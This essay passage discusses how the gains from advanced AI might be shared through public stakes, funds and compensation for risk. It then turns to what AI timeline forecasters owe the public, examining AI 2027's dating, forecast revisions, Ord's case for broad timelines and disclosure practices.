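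Plans for public ownership were larger but remained proposals. *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* (Hill and Menke) describes a plan by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for six leading companies to give the American government 5 per cent stakes, together worth about $800 billion. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed taking 50 per cent of the major AI companies, a stake that *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) values at $7 trillion. If a permanent fund spent 4 per cent of its value each year, it could pay each American about $94 annually under Altman's plan and about $820 under Sanders's.

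President Trump said in June that the government might take stakes in AI companies, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). But the White House accord that he and six companies signed in September covers safety controls and doesn't require anyone to share profits. No major government appears to have enacted a tax or fund designed to share the gains from transformative AI.

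Public ownership would also give the government a reason to favour rapid development, because a pause would lower the value of its shares. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman suggests that the companies may want such a fund partly as insurance against regulation. A government could reduce this conflict of interest by putting the shares in an independent trust, though voters who received the dividends might still oppose a pause.

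### Whether the promises would hold

OpenAI has already replaced one promise to share its profits. In 2019 it said that its first investors could earn no more than 100 times their investment and that its non-profit would receive the rest. The 2025 reorganisation replaced this cap with ordinary shares and left the non-profit with 26 per cent of the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions before allowing the change, so the original arrangement gave the public some protection. But the non-profit's stake could be worth far less than everything above a cap, especially if the company made the enormous profits the cap was designed for.

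Promises to share the gains are easiest to secure while companies still need workers, public approval and new investment. If machines later replace most workers, a strike will cost the owners little, and a government that depends on a few companies for its revenue will be reluctant to confront them. The Windfall Clause binds only companies that sign it, and O'Keefe and colleagues worry that even those companies could hide profits through accounting, exploit loopholes or refuse to pay.

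Giving people shares beforehand is safer than promising them money later, because going back on the arrangement would mean taking property they already own. The protection is still incomplete, since a company can dilute their stake by issuing new shares, or a government can change the law. The public also gets little control unless its shares carry enough votes. At Anthropic, which began trading in November, the founders' special share carries 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote and a separate trust chooses most of the board, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. This may help the founders keep their promise when other investors want higher profits, but a worker who hopes for help from the fund has no power to make them keep it.

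### People in other countries

Most of these schemes would pay only people in the country that adopted them. A farmer in Kenya would share the risk of an AI catastrophe but receive nothing from an American tax, fund or basic income. O'Keefe and colleagues consider international reach a main advantage of the Windfall Clause, but the payment in their example, divided among 8 billion people, would give each person only about $61 a year.

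Governments without large AI companies have few ways to raise the money themselves. If foreigners own the machines, the income from them leaves the country. Growiec and colleagues point out that this can make incomes at home more equal, but only by making the country poorer overall. They cite a proposal to base companies' contributions on their sales in each country, which would let Kenya, for example, collect from a foreign company that sold services there. But the payments would be small where few people could afford those services. Mint's *Safety net cue* argues that India may need to redesign its welfare system for the age of AI.

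Foreigners have a claim to a share of the gains even apart from the risk they bear. *Democratising AI* (2023) notes that generative AI gets much of its value from material produced over centuries by people, not all of whom lived in the countries where AI companies now make their profits. But rich countries have rarely accepted large duties to people abroad. They give about a third of 1 per cent of national income in foreign aid, less than half the 0.7 per cent target the United Nations adopted in 1970.

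### Work, standing and political voice

Money can replace the wages of a worker who loses her job, but she may also lose her social contacts, status and bargaining power. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, argues that governments should ask what will replace each of these. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that subsidising jobs could sometimes be better than handing out cash, because jobs can provide meaning as well as income.

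Research on unemployment suggests that money alone may not make up for losing a job. In 1998 Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann found that unemployed German men lost far more life satisfaction than their fall in income could explain. But in 2014 Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied when they officially retired, although their daily lives hardly changed. Much of the harm of unemployment may therefore come from failing to do what other people expect. If hardly anyone had a job, that expectation might weaken, and a secure income might be enough for many people.

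Money can make up for lost income more easily than for lost political influence. Workers have influence now partly because they can withhold their labour and because governments need their taxes. Someone who lives on a state payment has less power to resist if officials threaten to cut it. Besides the money, she would need protected voting rights and courts that could enforce her claim to it.

### Paying for a risk of death

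The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophic, because no one could be compensated after an extinction. If an accident harmed one company but also had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected loss of life would be $80 billion, valuing each life at $10 million. The threat of such damages would make developers more careful, but the money would normally go to the injured company, and everyone else whose life was at risk would receive nothing.

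Developers could instead pay everyone in advance, so that people could use the money before any catastrophe. At the same value per life, compensating everyone for a 1 per cent risk of extinction would cost $800 trillion, nearly seven times the world's yearly output. The $50 billion that Anthropic promised would cover a risk of only about one in 1.6 million. Using a lower value for people in poor countries would reduce the cost, but it would treat their deaths as less serious. People might accept less money if they also expected cures and longer lives, though those benefits would come only if the technology worked and catastrophe was avoided.

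Sharing can still make a gamble less unfair. If everyone will get the treatments that advanced AI makes possible, even the 45-year-old in the earlier example can gain from the gamble. Her country would need an enforceable right to the treatments before the launch, because a company that had already succeeded would no longer need her cooperation. Even then, she might prefer not to risk the years she has left, and none of these schemes would let her refuse.

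## What forecasters owe the public when they say how soon the transition will come

A country that wants to secure an enforceable right to new treatments before a launch needs to know roughly how long it has to negotiate. A student choosing a profession and a parliament planning a two-year inquiry also need to know roughly when the transition will come. Nearly everyone in these positions depends on forecasters, whose estimates of when advanced AI will arrive differ by decades.

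A misleading forecast can also undermine consent, by weakening both people's understanding of a proposal and their freedom to refuse it. Suppose a surgeon tells a patient that she has one year to live without an operation when she probably has ten. She may agree to surgery this month that she would otherwise have postponed, so her signature does not show that she agreed knowing her real options. Voters deciding about superintelligence could make a similar mistake, since the best launch date in Bostrom's scenarios depends partly on how far away AGI is.

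A forecast can also make refusal look pointless. An eclipse will happen whatever people decide, but advanced AI will arrive only if companies build it, investors pay for it and governments allow it. Anyone who calls it inevitable is predicting that all of them will go ahead, and people who believe the prediction have less reason to object. The technology isn't inevitable, because governments could restrict all the companies at once, though a single company may be right that its own withdrawal would change little.

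### How much evidence a warning needs

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid value judgements when they accept or reject a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists must decide how much is enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, a manufacturer needs much stronger evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner also wondered what probability of safety the Manhattan Project's scientists had required before the Trinity test. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

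Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept hypotheses, because they can report a probability and let other people decide what to do. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 10 per cent has already accepted that the evidence supports that figure. In 2000 the philosopher Heather Douglas added that values also affect earlier stages of research. In her main example, pathologists studying rats exposed to dioxin had to decide whether doubtful spots on liver slides were cancers, and their decisions made the chemical look more or less dangerous. AI forecasters make similar choices about which trends to extrapolate and what will count as AGI.

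Jeffrey's advice to report probabilities is still valuable when a forecast concerns everyone. A forecaster cannot keep all her own values out of a probability, but reporting it lets the people at risk decide for themselves what to do.

Douglas also argues that values may affect how much evidence is enough, but may not replace evidence. The severity of a danger can justify speaking up on weaker evidence, but it does not make the danger more likely.

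A simple rule makes this more precise. Let *p* be the probability that the event will happen, *C* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a missed warning. Someone who warns pays *C* if the event does not happen, so her expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. Someone who stays silent pays *M* if it does happen, so his expected cost is *pM*. Warning is better if

*pM* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C*/(*C* + *M*).

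If a missed warning costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the bar is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent.

| Cost of a missed warning, compared with a false alarm | Probability needed to warn | False alarms among warnings given exactly at that probability |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times | 20% | 80% |
| 9 times | 10% | 90% |
| 99 times | 1% | 99% |

A forecaster who follows the 10 per cent rule may warn people about something that probably won't happen, but she must not present it as likely. The size of the danger already lowers the probability at which a warning is justified, so if she also exaggerates how likely the event is, she counts the danger twice.

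Exaggeration also harms people whose stakes differ from the forecaster's. Suppose the true probability is 10 per cent, but she announces 60 per cent to make sure a ministry draws up an emergency plan. The plan is cheap enough that the ministry would have drawn it up at 10 per cent anyway. But a worker who would stop paying into his pension only if the probability were above 50 per cent now stops because of false information.

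The rule assumes that a warning prevents the whole loss. If it would prevent only a third of the loss, *M* must fall to a third of its value, and the threshold in the 10 per cent example rises to 25 per cent. Repeated false alarms can make later warnings less effective. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of warnings had been false alarms, presumably because some residents had learned to ignore them.

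### Who pays for the errors

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, describes the risks of governments preparing too late and of regulating too hastily. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards. If governments prepare in the 2020s and it does not arrive until 2050, they will mainly have paid early for expertise and monitoring that would be useful anyway. But hasty regulation can favour large companies over new ones and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. Sarma and colleagues also warn that appeals to catastrophe can be used to defend almost any amount of precaution.

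These harms depend on what people do with the warning. A government that trains more inspectors loses little if the forecast is wrong, so it should act on a low probability. A long ban on AI research could lead to patients' deaths, so it needs a better justification. A false alarm can also seriously harm individuals, who may abandon a degree, spend their savings or live with years of needless dread.

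Forecasters usually bear only a small part of the harm from a false alarm or a missed warning. An alarming forecast can bring its author readers and donations. If it proves wrong, he loses some reputation, but readers who acted on it may lose their savings. A company may benefit from a false prediction that powerful AI is near, because investors may fund it in the meantime. A missed warning would harm the forecaster along with everyone else, but the others had no part in his decision to stay silent. No forecaster is therefore well placed to choose the values of *C* and *M* for everybody.

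### *AI 2027* and the year in its title

The best-known recent warning is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the non-profit AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It is a detailed chronological story in which an invented company called OpenBrain automates coding and then AI research, and its systems become superintelligent during 2027. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI. In 2021 he wrote a similar story about the years to 2026, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes as a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of what followed.

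There were good reasons to write *AI 2027* as a concrete story. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote it, describes a trade-off between detail and likelihood. Vague statements are more likely to be true, but a detailed story gives people specific hypotheses to examine, even if any particular one is unlikely. Readers can ask which step they doubt, and events can later show which steps were wrong.

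The date in the title of *AI 2027* is harder to defend. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the group began its first draft in January 2024. That means he thought AGI was as likely to arrive by 2027 as later. By the time *AI 2027* was published, his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

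Kokotajlo and his co-authors say that 2027 was still close to their modal (single most likely) year. The mode comes before the median because AI can be delayed by decades but can arrive only a few years earlier than expected. Similarly, a builder might expect a job to take six months even though the steps add up to four, because something usually goes wrong. Kokotajlo explained online that moving the story back a year would have taken a lot of extra time and changed few of its implications. A footnote on the website recorded his later median.

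Lifland argued in another online discussion that using the mode is acceptable if it is not at an extreme of the distribution and the authors are open about it. Critics replied that most people would read the title as a prediction and dismiss the whole subject if nothing dramatic happened in 2027. One critic, who himself regards advanced AI as extremely dangerous, said the authors had sacrificed credibility for short-term attention. Defenders thought a title without a date would have attracted far fewer readers. Kokotajlo later said that "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been a better title.

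The warning rule supports publishing the scenario, because its authors gave an early arrival far more than a 10 per cent chance, but it does not justify a title that makes a minority possibility look like their central forecast. Many more people see a title than read a footnote. The authors could have kept the story and put the range of dates on the first page.

Newspapers then added errors of their own. According to the AI Futures Project, articles in *The Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Four outlets compared the old modal year, 2027, with a date from the group's new forecasting model, and one of them, the *Washington Post*, also compared it with Kokotajlo's new median. Both comparisons exaggerated how far the forecast had slipped, because the authors' medians were already later than 2027 when they published the scenario. Kokotajlo's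 median for AGI had moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030. The authors admitted that they had not reported their earlier medians very prominently.

### How the forecast changed

The table gives the median dates that the AI Futures Project reports for its two authors. These dates are forecasts of when AI will be able to equal or beat the best human experts in nearly every kind of mental work.

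| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, at publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The last row comes from subtracting the shift of about a year and a half reported in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The forecasts shifted mainly because AI agents had improved at coding faster than the forecasters expected. In METR's measurements, the length of coding task that AI could complete had been growing quickly, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the task length he thought AI would need to handle before it could replace a company's programmers, from three years of human work to one.

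*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which followed in August, moved the dates slightly earlier again. It also cleared up a serious ambiguity. Earlier forecasts had not made clear whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and some of the forecasters had assumed that nothing would slow it. From then on, the forecasts would apply only if development went as fast as was technically feasible. This matters for consent because the forecasts no longer include a hidden prediction that the public will fail to stop the technology.

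Forecasters should change their estimates as they learn from evidence, so frequent revisions do not show carelessness. These forecasters moved their estimates both earlier and later. But because the estimates shifted by several years within a single year, readers should put little weight on any particular date.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. The scenario predicted that the best model would score 85 per cent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, but the best score was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The scenario also put OpenBrain, its fictional leading company,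 three to nine months ahead of its rivals, whereas the AI Futures Project thought the real leader was ahead by two months at most.

The 65 per cent figure comes from averaging whole categories of prediction, such as computing power and revenue. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75 per cent. The forecasters also disclosed an error in a graph they had shared with the scenario. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete grew at 66 per cent of the pace shown on that graph, but at about the pace predicted on a corrected one.

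By August 2026 they estimated the overall pace at 70 to 90 per cent. However, they had dropped some older predictions from the comparison, including those for mid-2025 benchmarks, which may account for part of the improvement. They admitted several misses. There was no sign that China had merged its AI projects, the leading American companies were less secure than in the story, and a survey did not show the predicted rise in public attention to AI.

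At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the story's 2027 events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. This calculation is tentative because progress up to 2026 is only weak evidence about the story's decisive step, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence follows within a year.

The forecasters graded their own predictions, so they had an interest in a good result. But they published each prediction with its verdict, so others can dispute them. They also paid $500 to an outside critic who found mistakes in their forecasting model, although they rejected his main conclusion. In July 2025 Lifland moved his median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to that model.

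### Errors in both directions

*AI 2027* overestimated the pace of most of what its authors measured, and other forecasters made similar mistakes. Respondents to a survey about progress in 2025 expected the best SWE-bench Verified score to reach 88 per cent by the end of the year, but it reached only 81 per cent. They also underestimated the leading AI companies' revenue, expecting only about half of what the companies actually earned. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later.

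Some experts have erred in the other direction. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a large panel of experts in April and May 2026, and their median date for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The institute used a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform a highly skilled professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

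On the forecasting website Metaculus, the average forecast of the time remaining until AGI fell from about 50 years to about five within five years. The median forecast for the first general AI system then moved later, from around 2031 at the end of 2024 to October 2032 by July 2026. Forecasters therefore thought AGI was hardly any closer than it had been about a year and a half earlier.

Readers therefore can't correct every AI forecast by adding or subtracting a few years, because the same group can overestimate a model's test scores and underestimate what customers will pay for it. Accurate forecasts of next year's test scores are also weak evidence of skill at predicting AGI, since no forecast of its arrival could have come true yet. Sarma and colleagues cite a study of 95 earlier predictions of human-level AI, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts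 or from past forecasts that had failed.

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. In a survey of thousands of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that could do every task better than people, and 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. Most readers would not notice the difference between these two questions, yet the answers are 69 years apart. One year earlier, the medians were 2060 and 2164.

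### The case for stating a wide range

Toby Ord argues in "Broad Timelines" (2026) that most people should adopt a wide distribution over many years rather than a short or long timeline. Well-informed people disagree greatly, and anyone who settles on a narrow range must assume that the others see things less clearly. Many of the experts have wide distributions themselves, and Ord's main example is Kokotajlo.

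In the distribution Ord discusses, Kokotajlo puts 2028 as the most likely year for AI to match top human experts, but he gives only a 27 per cent chance that it will do so by then. His median is 2030. His 80 per cent interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the distribution, runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord calculates that the distribution implies a 28 per cent chance during the current American presidential term, 35 per cent during the next, 13 per cent during the one after that and 24 per cent later.

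A policymaker who heard only "2030" would probably imagine a date between 2029 and 2031. Ord thinks she would understand Kokotajlo's view better if she were told that the transition could come any time from next year to six presidential terms from now, with a one-in-five chance that it falls outside that range. He also points out that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened.

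Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80 per cent interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He gives it about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, double the 10 per cent bar. So he also supports an early warning and wants governments to do more to prepare for a sudden arrival. But he objects to planning only for that case, because a book or a new research institute that takes five years to have an effect would still have an 80 per cent chance of being in time.

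He expects some officials to misuse uncertainty by choosing whichever date suits them. He replies that a mayor who learns that a nearby volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year must not plan as if it will stay quiet. Officials also can't wait for forecasters to agree, because that may not happen until the technology has arrived.

A range as wide as 3 to 100 years is hard to prove wrong within anyone's lifetime, so a careless forecaster can use it to avoid accountability. People planning their lives may also find it useless. Some researchers accept Ord's distribution but still think most safety work should assume an early arrival, because that would be more dangerous and leave less time to respond.

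Ord's paper and *AI 2027* disagree less than their titles suggest. Both give a substantial chance to early arrival and to late arrival. Forecasters can tell a detailed story about arrival in one year while holding a wide distribution over dates, as long as they tell readers how likely they think that year is.

### Forecasts as claims to authority

Other critics worry less about the accuracy of forecasts than about who makes them. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares essays that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei published in late 2024. Altman's is about a thousand words long and Amodei's about ten thousand, and Amodei's is much more cautious in tone, but Barkett finds the same four moves in both. In Barkett's reading, both men deny being prophets while making prophecies, present AGI as the next stage of history, acknowledge risks within an optimistic story, and imply that their own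 companies are needed to make AGI go well.

Barkett argues that such essays rule out alternatives without arguing against them. They do not mention slower development or development under different institutions. They present people in poor countries as future beneficiaries who have no part in deciding what the future should be. This bears directly on consent because people cannot choose an option that nobody has mentioned.

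However, Barkett examined only two essays and did not test whether readers were persuaded. The public also hears from many others, including critics of both companies. Amodei's 2026 call for the industry to pace its progress, discussed earlier, shows that a chief executive can present the speed of development as a choice, though he may still be claiming authority over that choice.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) uses "deep hype" for promises so large and distant that nobody can check them in the present, which lets the people making them keep attracting money and attention. It claims that companies' changing AGI timelines often reflect funding cycles and competition, with companies describing AGI as near when they want investment and as distant when anyone might hold them to a date.

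His evidence for that claim is a list of statements. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2028. In September 2024 Altman suggested that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, and a month later Amodei wrote that powerful AI might come as early as 2026. These dates concern different kinds of system, so they do not show that anyone changed his forecast to suit investors. Legg repeated his 2028 forecast in 2023, long after Google had bought DeepMind. To test the accusation, researchers would have to compare each leader's forecasts over time with his company's fundraising.

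A forecaster's financial interest is a reason to check a forecast, but it does not make the forecast false. One way to check a forecast is to restate it as a claim that events could prove wrong. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines what would have to happen for that prediction to come true and puts the chance at around 6 per cent. Under the warning rule, a probability that low justifies a warning about early 2027 only if a missed warning would do at least about 16 times as much harm as a false alarm. The post gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but asks for clearer definitions and for predictions of what should happen before then.

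### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast about AI can affect when AI arrives. Sarma and colleagues compare such forecasts with Moore's law, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip doubled at regular intervals. Chip companies began using it to plan their research, and Moore later described it as more or less self-fulfilling, because companies expected rivals to overtake them if they fell behind the predicted pace.

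AI forecasts may work in a similar way by attracting money and talented staff. In 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, and Belsunces Gonçalves notes that the stated purpose of the round was to fund AGI research. That fits the theory but does not prove it, since investors could also see the company's revenue growing fast. Nobody appears to have measured how much of the investment was due to forecasts of AGI.

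Forecasts also affect policy. When American officials drafted limits on selling advanced chips to China, they considered that the limits might push China to build its own chip industry. Ord says they gave this less weight because they were focused on short timelines. If advanced AI arrives in 2035, China will have had 13 years to catch up, and the policy could leave China ahead.

A warning about a race can encourage that race. In a 2025 interview with the *New York Times*, Vice President JD Vance said he had read *AI 2027*. Asked about a pause, he worried that China would not pause too. Many American politicians already had that worry, so the scenario may not have caused it. But the "missile gap" shows how a mistaken forecast can encourage an arms race. In the late 1950s American intelligence agencies projected that the Soviet Union might soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. John F.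 Kennedy campaigned on the supposed gap in 1960 and then expanded the American arsenal, although by September 1961 the agencies had cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25.

Forecasters deciding whether to issue a warning should consider whether it could start a race to build the technology. The warning may then make the danger more likely, which is a harm even if the forecast proves correct. A successful warning can also make its author look foolish. If governments respond to a forecast of superintelligence in 2030 by slowing development, and 2030 passes without it, critics may say there was never any danger. A forecaster can guard against both problems by saying what would happen under different policies, which also shows the public that it has a choice.

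### Whether to withhold reasons for thinking AI is far off

Some AI safety researchers have wondered whether to explain publicly why they think AGI may be distant. A convincing explanation usually lists abilities that current systems lack. A company could use that list as a research plan, so on this view, withholding the explanation delays AGI.

Other researchers doubt that silence achieves much. Companies generally know what their systems cannot do but have difficulty fixing it. It is also hard to persuade researchers to abandon their own projects for someone else's idea. A writer can often point out a mistake in an argument for short timelines without suggesting any new method. If the reasons for expecting a delay are good, somebody else will probably publish them.

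Silence is also harmful. If researchers publish their reasons for expecting AI soon but withhold their reasons for expecting it later, even someone who carefully reads everything published will conclude that AI is closer than the full evidence suggests. Safety researchers may then neglect work that would take ten years, and other people may neglect their savings or their health. A doctor who tells a patient only the reasons to operate immediately has not obtained informed consent, even if everything she says is true.

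A few technical details might be dangerous to publish. In that case, a forecaster can give her honest probability and say that she is withholding some of her reasons for it. Readers may trust her less, but they will know that the published evidence is incomplete.

One researcher argued that unless there is extremely strong evidence that AGI is far away, people should communicate as if it is near, because the public can absorb only one idea at a time and will drop the word "probably" anyway. Another replied that many listeners, including some of the most important, can tell "there is a substantial chance within ten years" from "it is near", and will distrust anyone who pretends to be sure. The second position is more persuasive, because a speaker who leaves out the uncertainty also keeps it from people who would have understood it.

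### How audiences read forecasts

Researchers have barely tested how the public reads AI timelines, though the newspaper errors about *AI 2027* suggest that even journalists confuse a likely year with a confident prediction. There is better evidence from other subjects, such as climate change. David Budescu and colleagues found that readers of climate reports took "very likely" to mean much less than the 90 per cent or more that the scientists intended. Readers in many countries came closer to the intended meaning when the reports gave the number next to the words.

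Forecasters sometimes fear that the public will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, in which people read facts with or without a statement of uncertainty. A numerical range reduced trust only slightly, while a vague verbal statement reduced it more. The facts, such as unemployment figures, had narrow ranges, so a range of many decades might reduce trust more.

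Three numbers may be enough to convey a forecast for most purposes. American universities often publish the 25th and 75th percentile test scores of their students, and applicants seem to understand them. When someone asked Ord how to explain timelines to people who don't think in distributions, he suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040.

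### Practices that each side could accept

*AI 2027*, Ord and the critics of corporate forecasts differ on what a forecast should do, but several rules for publishing one are compatible with all three views and don't require agreement about when AI will arrive.

A forecaster should give a range with probabilities, and present it as prominently as any single year. She should also define the event and state what she assumes about policy. For example, someone who shared the view that Ord attributes to Kokotajlo, and assumed that nobody slows development, could write, "I think there is a one-in-ten chance that AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive work by 2027, an even chance by 2030, and a one-in-ten chance that it will take until well after 2050." This sentence warns the public that the transition could come soon, while also showing that it could take decades.

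Interim predictions would make wide forecast ranges easier to test. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 should be able to name something AI will do in 2027 that someone who expects AGI in 2050 would not predict. Sarma and colleagues suggest several signs that should make people with longer timelines reconsider, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research.

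Forecasters should disclose who pays them and whether they own shares in AI companies. The funding of the tests that forecasts rely on should be disclosed too. OpenAI funded the mathematics test FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems, but the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced a model's results. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting organisations to be independent of the companies whose future they predict. They disclosed that language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had produced most of the first draft of their report.

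Forecasters should publish their revisions and keep old forecasts easy to find. They should compare medians with medians, use the same definition each time, and explain whether new evidence, a corrected mistake or a different assumption caused the change. If they grade their own predictions, they should include the failed ones. Companies could follow the same rules when their chief executives give dates in essays and interviews, which reach far more people than any technical forecast.
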